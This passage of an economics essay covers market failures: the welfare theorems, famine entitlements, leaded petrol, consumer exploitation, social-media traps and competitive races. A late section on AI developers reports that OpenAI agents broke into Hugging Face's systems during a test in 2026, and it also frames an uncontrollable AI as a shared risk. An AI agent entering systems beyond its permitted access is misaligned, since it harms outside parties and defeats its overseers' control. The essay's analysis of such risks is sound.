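An economy may therefore have several equilibria. At one set of prices wheat might be expensive and cloth cheap, so that farmers do well and have the larger welfare weights. At another set the weavers do well and have the larger weights, although the same people still own the same fields and looms. An observer who knew everybody's tastes and property still could not tell which weighted sum of welfare the market would maximise. The result shows only that this is possible for suitably chosen tastes and holdings, not that actual markets move between such states. Ruling it out requires further assumptions that guarantee a single, stable equilibrium, and Sen calls these "no mean demands either".

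Economists often avoid the difficulty by modelling a whole economy as one "representative consumer". In 1953 Terence Gorman worked out when total demand behaves in this way regardless of how income is distributed. Roughly, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way, so that person i's demand has the form

xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p) mᵢ

where mᵢ is her income and b(p), the way she divides an extra dollar among goods, is the same for everybody. Adding up over people then gives a total that depends on total income and not on who has it. Few real populations come close. Say that a rich household spends 5 cents of an extra dollar on food and a poor one spends 50. Moving 100 dollars from the rich household to the poor one raises spending on food by 45 dollars, although prices and total income are the same as before.

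Rosa and Tom satisfy Gorman's condition because they have identical tastes and would spend an extra dollar the same way. An economist could represent them as one consumer who owns all 100 units, but that consumer's preferences would be the same if Rosa owned 50 units instead of 90. So even when a market's demand is as coherent as one person's, it reveals preferences only about total quantities.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, proposed markets as a counterexample to some theorists' claim that any system others cannot exploit must act as if it maximised a single utility function. Exploiting a system here means leading it through a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leave it where it began, minus some of its resources. Traders turn down deals that make them worse off, so nobody can drain a market in this way. But which deals the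 market accepts depends on how wealth is distributed inside it, which an outsider cannot tell from prices and total holdings alone.

Nate Soares illustrated the claim in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) with an example that is simplified here. Alice's utility is 2 ln p + ln m, where p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms she has, and Bob's is ln p + 2 ln m. The market contains 100 of each, and an outsider offers 20 peppers for 20 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, she accepts, since her utility rises from 13.8 to about 14.0. If Bob owns nearly everything, he refuses, since his would fall from 13.8 to about 13.6. Whether the offer is accepted depends on who owns the goods, even when the total stock is the same, so no utility function defined over that stock can describe the market.

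Soares did not think this settled the question. He suggested defining the market's preferences over who gets what, and he argued that capable traders would also find ways to stop passing up easy gains. Suppose an outsider offers to take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and later offers to give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice refuses the first offer and Bob refuses the second, though the two trades together would have gained them two peppers. If they agree beforehand to accept both, and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper.

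This persuaded Wentworth. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell withdrew the earlier conclusion and argued that traders have a reason to keep signing such contracts until the group acts like a single maximiser. They acknowledged several gaps. One is that traders may disagree about which offers are likely to come, in which case no contract may appeal to all of them. They also challenged economists who deny that real markets have a representative agent to explain why, if such contracts are missing, nobody has become rich by arranging them. Part of the answer may be that negotiating and enforcing contracts among millions of people would cost more than it gained.

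If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a market of sufficiently capable traders would have one coherent set of preferences, but not an impartial one. Alice and Bob can strike a bargain because each has something the other needs, even if it is only the power to refuse. Someone with no peppers, mushrooms or work to sell gets no say in the contract.

### Starving in an efficient market

Standard versions of the theory rule out starvation by assuming that everybody could survive without trading, which hardly anyone in a modern economy could do. In *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, Coles and Hammond (1993) dropped this assumption and found that the first welfare theorem still held. A competitive market could be in an efficient equilibrium while some people died of hunger.

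Their main example is a farming economy, illustrated here with round numbers. It has 100 farmers, each of whom can do 2 units of work and needs 1 unit of corn to live. Growing a unit of corn takes 1 unit of work and 1 unit of land. There are 150 units of land, enough to feed 150 people, but 60 of the farmers own all of it and the other 40 own none.

Working the land takes only 75 people. If all 100 were alive and looking for work, competition among them would drive the wage towards zero, and those without land would starve. In equilibrium the wage is just enough to keep a landless worker alive. The 60 owners and 15 landless people work, and the other 25 die. The owners then have 2.25 units of corn each, on average. If they gave up enough to feed the 25, they would still have about 1.83 each, well above what they need. But they would have less than before, so the outcome in which 25 people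 starve is Pareto efficient.

Coles and Hammond found that several policies would keep everyone alive in this economy, including redistributing the land and paying every person a grant funded by an income tax. Food subsidies would not save anyone, because the land employs 75 people whatever corn costs, and cheaper corn only lowers the wage they can survive on.

The 25 deaths in Coles and Hammond's economy result from competition together with the distribution of land. The economy has no monopolies, taxes or other departures from free competition. People often assume that such departures are the cause when markets let people starve, in which case freer markets might be the cure. The farmers in this economy are artificial, with a single fixed method of growing corn and nowhere else to look for work.

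In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen used "entitlement" for the set of goods a person can legally obtain with what she owns, earns or has a claim to. He argued that a famine can begin when a group's entitlements collapse, even if the total food supply doesn't, and that some real famines have begun this way.

His best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which by his estimate killed about three million people. He calculated that the supply of food grains that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent above that of 1941, when there had been no famine. But wartime spending had pushed up prices. In Calcutta, the price of a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) rose from 13 or 14 rupees in December 1942 to 37 rupees by the following August. Farm labourers' wages did not keep up. What fishermen and village barbers sold bought far less rice than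 before, partly because their customers were cutting back to pay for food. Sharecroppers, who were paid in rice, suffered less, and many workers in Calcutta received subsidised rations. *Democracy and Markets* observes that merchants can cause such a disaster merely by exercising their normal right to raise the price of grain and pay less for what the poor have to sell.

Sen's claim that there was roughly enough rice now looks doubtful. Critics have disputed his supply figures, which relied on official crop forecasts. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had misread his evidence and that Bengal had suffered a severe shortage, though Sen defended his reading of the figures in a reply. The historian Mark Tauger later drew attention to a fungal disease that attacked the winter rice crop of 1942. Records from two research stations suggest that many varieties yielded less than half as much as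 in the year before, though two stations may not represent the whole province. Officials judged crops largely by eye and could easily have missed the extent of the loss. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda also concludes that the shortage was real, and he blames the wartime government for not bringing in enough grain.

Whether Bengal had enough rice matters for what would have saved people. If it did, giving money to the poor would have let them buy it. If it did not, money alone would have raised the price further and shifted some of the hunger onto others, unless more grain arrived. The size of the harvest matters less for whose wants prevailed, because a poor harvest can explain why somebody went hungry but not why it was mostly the rural poor. The market alone does not explain that either, because the authorities had removed boats and rice from coastal districts for fear of a Japanese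 invasion, other provinces had restricted grain exports, and the government gave priority to feeding Calcutta.

In 1973, drought ruined the harvest in Ethiopia's Wollo province, although national food production was only modestly below normal. On Hayek's account, scarcity should raise the price of grain in Wollo and draw in supplies from elsewhere. But Sen found that prices in Dessie, the provincial capital, rose very little, and that some grain was leaving the province. Farmers whose crops had failed had lost both their food and their income, so their need for grain did not add to demand. Stephen Devereux and others have objected that food was scarce within Wollo, and that poor transport did more to keep it out than Sen allowed. Better transport can relieve a famine, as railways seem to have done in colonial India, but traders bring grain to a hungry district only if someone there can pay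 for it.

### Redistribute, then trade

Defenders of markets reply with the second welfare theorem, which states that, under further conditions, a competitive market can reach any Pareto efficient allocation if someone first redistributes wealth in the right way. If 50 and 50 is the better outcome for Rosa and Tom, someone can transfer 40 units from Rosa to Tom and leave prices alone. The objection to 90 and 10 then applies to the initial distribution of wealth rather than to the market.

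Governments often try to help the poor by fixing the price of bread or rent, which weakens the signals that show where goods are scarce. Giving people money leaves those signals in place, and in Coles and Hammond's economy it works where cheaper food fails. Paul Samuelson, one of the founders of modern welfare economics, held that the invisible hand maximises total utility only if the state first makes the distribution of "dollar votes" ethically proper. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) quotes this as a serious charge against free markets, since it would make the system's justice depend on a strong government.

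The further conditions are hard to meet. The proof requires convexity, which roughly means that people like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes and that firms gain nothing from operating on a large scale. A railway with heavy fixed costs violates convexity. Hammond shows that an efficient plan may require a producer to run at a loss at the prices meant to support the plan, so a profit-maximising firm would shut down. An economy may also have several equilibria, so even after the right redistribution it could settle in a worse one than the government intended.

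The most serious objection, however, is that the theorem requires the transfers to be *lump-sum*, which means that the amount someone pays or receives doesn't depend on anything she can change. An income tax is not lump-sum. Say that an hour of Rosa's work is worth 50 dollars to her employer and that she would do it for 35. A 40 per cent tax leaves her at most 30, so she stays at home and the gain of 15 dollars is lost.

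To avoid such losses, a government would have to tax Rosa on what she *could* earn, not what she does earn, and pay Tom according to needs that he could not exaggerate. But Rosa knows her abilities better than any tax office does, and she would have good reason to understate them once she learned that they would determine her tax. Sen points out that economists have designed schemes that give people an incentive to be honest about how much they value a public good such as a park. Those schemes take the distribution of resources as given, so they don't reveal what a government would need to know to choose the right distribution.

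Some actual policies come fairly close to lump-sum transfers. A single, unexpected land reform takes land that its owners have already acquired, so they cannot avoid the loss by changing what they do, though they may stop improving their fields if they expect another reform. An equal cash grant to everyone does not depend on what anybody does, but the taxes that pay for it usually do. Governments therefore cannot make lump-sum transfers in the exact form the theorem requires, but they can make cruder transfers at a cost. In Rosa's case the cost was 15 dollars for an hour she did not work, which might be well worth paying if the tax on the hours she did work kept someone alive.

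The second welfare theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer transfers to price controls in many cases. It does not justify being satisfied with a market when nobody makes the transfers, since money that a government could have given a labourer but did not give him does not help him buy rice.

### What efficiency is worth

Sen begins *The Moral Standing of the Market* with the best case for valuing markets highly. Most of us would die without them, because we don't produce the things we need to survive. It seems natural to conclude that an institution so important to our interests must have a high moral standing. He then examines two ways of defending that conclusion, one based on rights and the other on results.

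The rights-based defence of markets holds that people may do as they like with what they own, including exchange it, and no one may interfere. On this view, a market does not need good results to be justified. Famine is a severe test of the view, because people can starve even when no one has stolen from them or broken a contract. A defender can accept that consequence, or allow that property rights can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. Sen finds it very hard to see why rights should hold without exception when exercising them has plainly terrible results. If famine can override them, the case for the market depends at least partly on what it does for people.

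A defence based on results has to explain why efficiency is valuable. The usual explanation is that in an inefficient arrangement somebody could gain without anyone else losing, and it seems perverse to forgo that gain. This is a good reason to move from an inefficient allocation to one that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, but not to prefer every efficient allocation to every inefficient one. Suppose that a government gives Rosa and Tom 45 units each and wastes the other 10. The market's allocation of 90 to Rosa and 10 to Tom is efficient, but moving to it would take 35 units from Tom and reduce the unweighted sum of their utilities from about 7.6 to 6.8. Many people would choose the wasteful arrangement, and the first welfare theorem does not show that they would be wrong.

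In *Markets and Freedoms*, Sen also argues for reassessing what competitive markets can be expected to achieve, judging them by freedom instead of by satisfied preferences. This argument relies less on self-interest, because the standard is whether people can pursue whatever they have decided to seek, which might be a cause or another person's welfare. Under suitable conditions, a competitive market can be efficient in this sense too, so that no rearrangement would give one person more freedom to pursue her ends without leaving someone else with less. But as with the original version of efficiency, an allocation can meet this standard even when one person has a great many options and another can choose only between selling his last field and going without food.

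## How profitable trade can harm people, and how far rules prevent it

In Coles and Hammond's farming economy, 25 people starve even though the first welfare theorem holds. Real markets usually break some of the theorem's conditions, and trade can then harm people in other ways, whoever owns the land. Traders may push part of their costs onto other people, and sellers may profit from what a buyer doesn't know or can't resist. A product may spread because life without it gets worse as more people have it. Firms may drop a safeguard that all of them would prefer to keep.

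### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose a coffee roastery can sell a sack of beans that is worth 10 dollars to the buyer and costs 6 dollars to produce. Smoke from the roasting does 7 dollars' worth of harm to the neighbours. At any price between 6 and 10 dollars, the buyer and the roaster gain 4 dollars between them. The neighbours lose 7, so everyone together is 3 dollars worse off:

(10 − 6) − 7 = −3

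The sale goes ahead anyway, because the two people who decide on it bear none of the 7 dollars. Economists call such a cost an externality. The usual remedy is a charge equal to the harm, an idea that goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. If the roaster has to pay 7 dollars for the smoke from each sack, his cost rises to 13 dollars. No buyer will pay that much, so the trade stops.

The main advantage of a charge over a ban is that it doesn't have to stop the trade. If the roaster could fit a filter that costs 1 dollar a sack and cuts the harm to 2 dollars, he would pay 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 dollars. He could still sell at 10, and everyone together would gain a dollar. The official who sets the charge doesn't need to know whether such a filter exists, because the charge gives the roaster a reason to look for one.

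Anton Korinek's *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the other standard tools. Governments can limit the quantity of a harmful activity or issue tradable permits for it. Korinek points out that all of them require a political choice about how much the harm counts. That choice is easy to get wrong. If officials value the harm from smoke at what the neighbours would pay to be rid of it, they will put a lower value on the same smoke in a poor district than in a rich one, because poor people have less money to pay with. The market gives poor people small welfare weights for the same reason.

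### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol shows how long an externality can last even when experts recognise it at the start. Car engines in the early 1920s "knocked" when fuel ignited too early, which kept manufacturers from building more powerful engines. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol stopped the knocking.

People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. According to William Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005), scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale warned GM about the lead additive for petrol, and a chemist who had worked on it for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, GM's Thomas Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale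 in February 1923. The next year GM and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Corporation to market it, leaving the word "lead" out of the name.

In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and had to be put in straitjackets. Five of them died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Public Health Service called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted at the conference that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how industry representatives answered that progress required the additive and that nobody had shown any harm to the public. The public health scientists wanted the companies to show that the additive was safe, but the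 companies put the burden of proof on the scientists.

The companies also claimed that nothing else would stop engines from knocking. Midgley knew this was false, since in 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol. The alternatives may well have cost more, though estimates varied widely. Midgley put alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while the Ford company reported 10 to 20 cents for alcohol. A penny's worth of lead treated a gallon of petrol. In 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could earn 3 cents a gallon on a fifth of the American market, or about 36 million dollars a year. Lead was this cheap partly because nobody charged for the damage it did. Korinek notes that the first welfare theorem concerns the use of existing resources and does not guarantee that markets will direct inventors towards the best inventions.

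In January 1926, an expert committee found "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline but warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and asked for further research. For about four decades, the industry paid for nearly all of that research. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, was both a university professor and Ethyl's medical director. He held that lead occurred naturally in the body and did no harm below a certain level. His evidence included lead he had found in farmers from a remote Mexican village.

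The geochemist Clair Patterson undermined this argument in 1965. While trying to measure the age of the earth, he discovered that lead from modern life had contaminated almost everything in his laboratory, including his own hair. Earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for a natural level. Needleman then collected the teeth of 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more lead did worse on every measure of school performance, after allowing for social class and other differences. (He later wrote about the history as a participant, and people working with the lead industry had accused him of manipulating his data. Official reviews cleared him.)

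*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers 2003) attributes the early use of lead in gasoline partly to ignorance of its dangers. Nobody in 1925 could have measured how much lead lowered children's test scores, and the explanation is reasonable for motorists. It fits GM much less well, because the company had the warnings in its files.

American regulators first required unleaded petrol to protect catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Car manufacturers planned to use the converters to make the steep cuts in other pollutants in exhaust that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol as a whole. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but lost in 1976, when the full appeals court held that the agency could act before it had proof of harm. In 1985 and 1986 the EPA cut the limit for leaded petrol from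 1.1 grams of lead a gallon to 0.1.

From late 1982, refiners could trade their allowances. If one refinery can remove a kilogram of lead for 1 dollar and another for 5, and each has to remove 100 kilograms, they would spend 600 dollars in total without trading. If the first removes all 200 kilograms and sells its spare allowance to the second, they remove the same amount of lead for 200 dollars. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading, along with a rule that let refiners save allowances, cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, though it probably also increased violations.

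In the mid-1970s, American children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead in each decilitre of blood. By 1996, Kovarik reports, the average was 3.6. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) combined 38 reports with an earlier review of 17 studies and found that blood lead fell in every region as petrol lead declined. Mumbai was an apparent exception because blood levels there stayed roughly constant, but it may support the link, since the lead in each litre of petrol fell by half while people burned about twice as much. The reduction in petrol lead was only one cause of the improvement. The United States also banned lead from household paint and plumbing, and in Christchurch, New Zealand, blood levels fell between 1978 and 1984 although the lead in petrol did not change.

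In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, nearly a century after it first went on sale. The World Bank had estimated in 1996 that the health care savings from switching to unleaded petrol were more than ten times the cost.

### Profiting from a weakness

Leaded petrol gave the motorists who bought it a smoother engine, but some trades harm the buyer. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe such trades in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They define "phishing" as getting people to do things that benefit the phisher but not them. The people who are phished, or "phools", may lack information, or they may know what is good for them but give in to an impulse.

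Their argument extends the familiar economic reasoning that if someone can profit by baking better bread, somebody will sooner or later do it. Somebody will also sooner or later exploit a weakness if there is profit in it, and the sellers who do so need not be wicked. In his review of the book, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2016) gives the example of sweets beside a supermarket till. A grocer who moves them out of children's reach loses sales, and may go out of business if margins are thin. Alchian's filter therefore retains the grocers who leave the sweets where they are, whatever their reasons.

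Arnold Kling, who reviewed the book for Econlib, was not persuaded. Akerlof and Shiller open with Cinnabon, a chain that sells cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls, where the smell draws people in. Kling replied that most people walk past, and that nobody mistakes the rolls for health food. He complained that the book offers no objective way to tell a seller who manipulates customers from one who gives them what they want. He also argued that if exploitation were the normal outcome, the sensible policy would be to avoid trade altogether, but most firms that survive seem to be decent.

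Kling is right that the argument establishes that sellers have an incentive, but not how often they succeed. Judging that requires cases in which buyers fail by their own standards. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, describes one such case at three American health clubs. Members on a monthly contract paid over 70 dollars a month and went about 4.3 times, so each visit cost them more than 17 dollars. The same clubs sold ten-visit passes at 10 dollars a visit. Most plausibly, members had overestimated how often they would go. Some may have wanted a contract that made each extra visit free, as von Weizsäcker suggests, to motivate themselves to exercise.

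He also points out that competition among clubs passes the profit from this mistake on to other customers. For example, a club might have fixed costs of 4,500 dollars a month and 100 members who each come four times a month. Fifty careless members pay 70 dollars each for a monthly contract, or 3,500 dollars in total. The other fifty buy single visits, and the club can break even by charging them 5 dollars a visit. If everyone bought single visits, it would have to charge 11.25 dollars. The careless members therefore pay 25 dollars a month more than they would if nobody made the mistake, and the careful ones pay 25 dollars less. Von Weizsäcker doubts that this is so bad, since it rewards people for thinking ahead. The transfer is harder to defend when the careless customers are poorer than the careful ones.

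The standard reply to Akerlof and Shiller is that reputation and learning correct such practices. A seller who relies on repeat business risks losing it by cheating, and an honest one can charge a little more because people trust him. This works well for coffee, because a customer can taste the product and go elsewhere the next day. It works badly for mortgages, which most people take out only once or twice, and for cigarettes, whose worst effects arrive decades later. Repeated use of opioid painkillers can even weaken a customer's ability to stop.

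Rival firms also have less reason to warn customers than one might expect. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). Suppose a new club in the gym example tells everyone that they will come less often than they think, and charges an honest 11.25 dollars a visit. A customer who learns this will buy single visits at the old club, where the careless members keep the price at 5 dollars, so the new club will have paid for an advertisement that sends customers to its rival.

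Von Weizsäcker would still put the burden of proof on the government. He thinks people's choices deserve provisional respect, whatever influenced them, until someone can show how a practice causes serious harm, as scientists did with smoking. That rule seems reasonable where mistakes do little harm, but leaded petrol shows how much harm it can allow when the industry under suspicion pays for the research.

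### Products that people buy because others have them

Even a well-informed, strong-willed person can be worse off because a product exists. A student may join a social media platform mainly because her friends make their plans there. Once she joins, it is a little harder for the next student to stay off.

Economists usually measure the value of a free service by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argued in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) that this measure is misleading when people dislike being left out. Someone might demand a large payment to quit alone because the service makes their life better, or only because it makes life worse for anyone who doesn't use it.

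To tell these apart, they ran an experiment with more than a thousand American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept their accounts. They then asked how much the student would need to be paid, or would pay, if other students at the university deactivated too. The answers could affect real payments, so students had some reason to answer honestly.

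| Average value to users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

A student with the average answers for TikTok would pay 28 dollars for nobody to use it. If her well-being in that case is set at 0, it is −28 when everyone including her uses TikTok, and −87 if she alone quits, which is 59 dollars lower. She stays because quitting alone would be worse, and the company can truthfully report that she chooses its product every day. By the estimates in this version of the study, about 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users would have been better off if the platform did not exist.

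In the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, Bursztyn and colleagues again found that the platforms had positive value on the usual measure and negative value once they counted the effect on non-users. But the result has limits. College students live close together and share a social life, so they may be unusually sensitive to what their peers use. Four weeks is a short time. Few of the students can have experienced a campus without these platforms, so they were partly guessing what it would be like, and some may have liked the idea of a healthier life more than they would have liked living it. The question also left other platforms running, and closing Instagram would not help if everyone moved to a close copy.

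A rival firm cannot easily sell the student a way out, because the student wants other people to stop using the platform. Parents in one school class can sometimes agree that none of their children will have a smartphone before a certain age. Millions of strangers would find it much harder to agree, so proposals for dealing with such traps tend to involve a rule that applies to everyone. Such a rule would override the wishes of users who like the platform as it is, and they may be close to half of all users.

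### Races that nobody wants to run

Sellers can be caught in the same way as the students. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns 1,000 dollars a month, but its waste lowers every farm's monthly earnings, including its own, by 1 dollar. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs 300 dollars a month to run.

If n of the other farms pollute, a farmer's monthly profit is

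- with a filter: 1,000 − 300 − n = 700 − n
- without a filter: 1,000 − 1 − n = 999 − n

Each farmer earns 299 dollars more without the filter, whatever the others do. If all thousand farmers reason this way, they all pollute and earn nothing, though each would have earned 700 dollars if everyone had filtered. A voluntary pact does not help, since every farmer gains by breaking it. A 300-dollar fine for polluting would work, because a farmer would then earn one dollar less without the filter than with it. All the farmers should vote for the fine, including those who would cheat if it did not exist.

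In the lake example, unlike the roastery, the people who cause the harm also suffer it. Alexander argues more broadly that competition rewards whoever gives up something valuable for an advantage. The others must then do the same, and the advantage disappears. He acknowledges that things such as spare resources and people's ability to coordinate slow this process. His claim is therefore about a pressure whose strength has to be checked in each case.

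Korinek adds that people differ in their scruples, so the person with the fewest qualms about a line of business is likely to take it up. He calls this "comparative advantage in immorality". Sometimes a scrupulous producer asks for a law to protect him from less scrupulous competitors. After Britain passed the Factories Act of 1833, which covered textile mills, the pottery manufacturer Josiah Wedgwood asked the government to extend it to potteries, according to Needleman and Gee. Lead was poisoning his workers, and he could not easily protect them while his competitors did not protect theirs. Other potters objected, and legal controls on lead came only some thirty years later.

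Some economists who otherwise favour free markets see the same pattern among companies that develop artificial intelligence. They reason that developers would receive the enormous profits from more capable systems, while the harm from a machine that nobody could control would fall on everyone. A firm that slows down loses ground to its rivals, and an employee who resigns can be replaced by someone nearly as good. Governments handle local smoke tolerably well because they can measure it and the people affected live under one jurisdiction. The danger from AI is global and disputed, and it may arrive long after the politicians responsible have left office. So the race might continue even if everybody in it would give up some wealth to reduce the risk.

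One objection is that company heads would also die in a catastrophe, so they have a strong selfish reason to be careful. How far this helps depends on the payoffs. Suppose there are two developers and the market is worth 10 points. They split it if they go at the same pace, and otherwise the faster one takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both race, 9 per cent if one does and 2 per cent if neither does. (These numbers are invented to show the structure of the problem.) One developer's expected payoffs are then:

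| Cost of a catastrophe to the developer | Its choice | If the rival races | If the rival slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | Race | 3 | 8.2 |
| 20 points | Slow down | −1.8 | 4.6 |
| 100 points | Race | −5 | 1 |
| 100 points | Slow down | −9 | 3 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 20 points, racing scores higher whatever the rival does, as polluting does on the lake, and only an enforced rule will change that. If the loss is 100 points, each developer would rather slow down if the other does too, but not alone. Developers who take the danger seriously might therefore need only a way to verify what their rivals are doing, which is easier to arrange than a system of punishments.

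In 2026 several developers talked much like players in the second game. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should set a pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

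OpenAI also stopped some work on its own. In July its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, it paused the training of its latest models. These decisions count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. But they followed failures that the company could expect to harm it too, through investigations and lost trust, and pausing for a few weeks harms a company much less than falling a year behind.

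Developers could try to agree among themselves on a slower pace. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back, usually for good reason, since they tend to raise prices. Even with an exemption, each company would be tempted to cheat, and the exemption might make a few companies very powerful.

### Whether governments can do better

In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that competitive outcomes are in general inefficient when people lack information or some markets are missing. A government could then make some people better off and nobody worse off, even if it knew no more than private traders and could not create the missing markets. Their result suggests that the examples so far are not just exceptions in a system that otherwise works as the first welfare theorem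 describes.

Fire insurance illustrates the reasoning. An insurer cannot see how many candles a household burns, so it charges every household the same premium. Each extra candle slightly raises the chance of a fire, and all the policyholders share the cost. Say that a candle adds 50 cents to expected claims, and that a tax of t dollars on each candle cuts sales by 100t candles. The reduction saves the policyholders 0.5 × 100t dollars. It also costs some buyers a pleasure they valued at slightly more than the old price, by t/2 on average. The net gain is

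50t − 50t²

A tax of 10 cents saves the policyholders 5 dollars, and the buyers lose 50 cents' worth of enjoyment, for a net gain of 4.50 dollars. When the tax is small, the saving is proportional to the tax and the loss to its square, so the saving is always larger if the tax is small enough. If the households are alike and the government returns the revenue to them, they all gain. The government cannot see who burns candles either, but it can tax candles at the shop.

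Information is imperfect everywhere, so Greenwald and Stiglitz's result means that competitive markets cannot in general be presumed efficient. It does not show that an actual government would improve on the market. To set the tax, officials have to know that candles cause fires and roughly how many. For most goods nobody knows the corresponding figure, and a tax that is too high also does harm. In this example, any tax above a dollar would leave people worse off than no tax.

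In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase questioned whether externalities need government intervention, since the people involved can bargain. The roastery's neighbours lose 7 dollars from a sale that gains the traders only 4. They could offer the traders 5 dollars to cancel it, which would leave the traders 1 dollar better off than if the sale had gone ahead, and the neighbours 2 dollars better off. If the neighbours had a legal right to clean air, the traders would have to pay them at least 7 dollars for their consent, which is more than the sale is worth to the traders. If someone clearly holds the right and bargaining costs nothing, the wasteful sale doesn't happen in either case, though the law still determines who would have to pay whom.

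Coase knew that bargaining is usually costly, and he concluded that one should compare the actual costs of each remedy, including doing nothing. If 700 neighbours each lose a cent, none of them will organise the others. Bargaining was never a realistic answer to leaded petrol, because the victims were mostly children, they did not know anyone was harming them, and no one could have traced the lead in a child's blood to a particular car.

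George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it operates mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the American board that licensed airlines, which had not allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Industries can win such rules because the gains go to a few firms while the losses are spread across many customers. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers 1 dollar each and brings ten firms 800,000 dollars each, for a net loss of 2 million dollars. No customer will give up an afternoon to fight over a dollar, but each firm could profitably spend hundreds of thousands on lobbying.

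The regulation of leaded petrol looks like a case of capture. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, which is supposed to protect competition, ordered rival sellers to stop criticising Ethyl's petrol and declared it "entirely safe" for motorists. The commissioners may have believed this, since the industry was paying for the research, and an industry that controls what regulators know has little need to corrupt them. Other parts of the government still acted against Ethyl. The Justice Department sued the company in 1937 for restraining competition and won in the Supreme Court in 1940.

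Stigler's argument is a stronger objection to careless regulation than to regulation in general. Von Weizsäcker notes that organised interests can produce too many rules, such as import duties that protect one industry at everyone else's expense, or too few. In the case of lead, they mostly produced too few.

### Who resists correction

A market has no aims, so it cannot resist reform in the way that a company can, though people who distrust markets often describe them as resisting every attempt at it. In the case of lead, particular firms resisted, and they changed sides when their interests changed. GM had done more than anyone to introduce leaded petrol, but it sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, after working on catalytic converters for several years. It later recommended the converters, which require unleaded petrol.

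Refiners changed sides too. The industry had opposed limits on lead since the 1920s, and in 1981 the Reagan administration set out to relax them. Alan Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, explains that many refiners turned against the plan because the public opposed it and because firms that had already paid for equipment to make unleaded petrol did not want competitors to escape the same expense. The EPA tightened the rules in October 1982. According to Newell and Rogers, by the mid-1980s only the makers of lead additives and the small refineries still opposed reducing lead. The large refiners supported the reduction out of self-interest, as Stigler would have expected, and their support led to lower levels of lead in children's blood.

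Still, resistance is to be expected. People who profit from a harm can spend the money on lawyers and favorable research, and the more they profit, the more they can spend. The victims are often scattered and may not know they are being harmed. Ethyl could afford to take the government to court, whereas Patterson lost his research funding and nearly lost his job. Replacing the people in charge would probably not have been enough, because if Ethyl's owners had withdrawn on grounds of conscience in 1925, another company would have had good reason to buy the patents. A rule that applied to every refiner eventually helped, together with a group of large firms that stood to lose if the government repealed it.

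## The evidence on what markets have done to people's lives

American refiners took the lead out of petrol because a regulator ordered them to, and trading allowances made it cheaper to do so. The market and the state both helped lower the levels of lead in children's blood, but we can't work out from price records how much each contributed. The same difficulty affects larger claims about how markets have helped or harmed people. Markets spread together with railways, vaccines, courts and schools, so if a country traded more and its people lived longer, something other than trade may be the reason.

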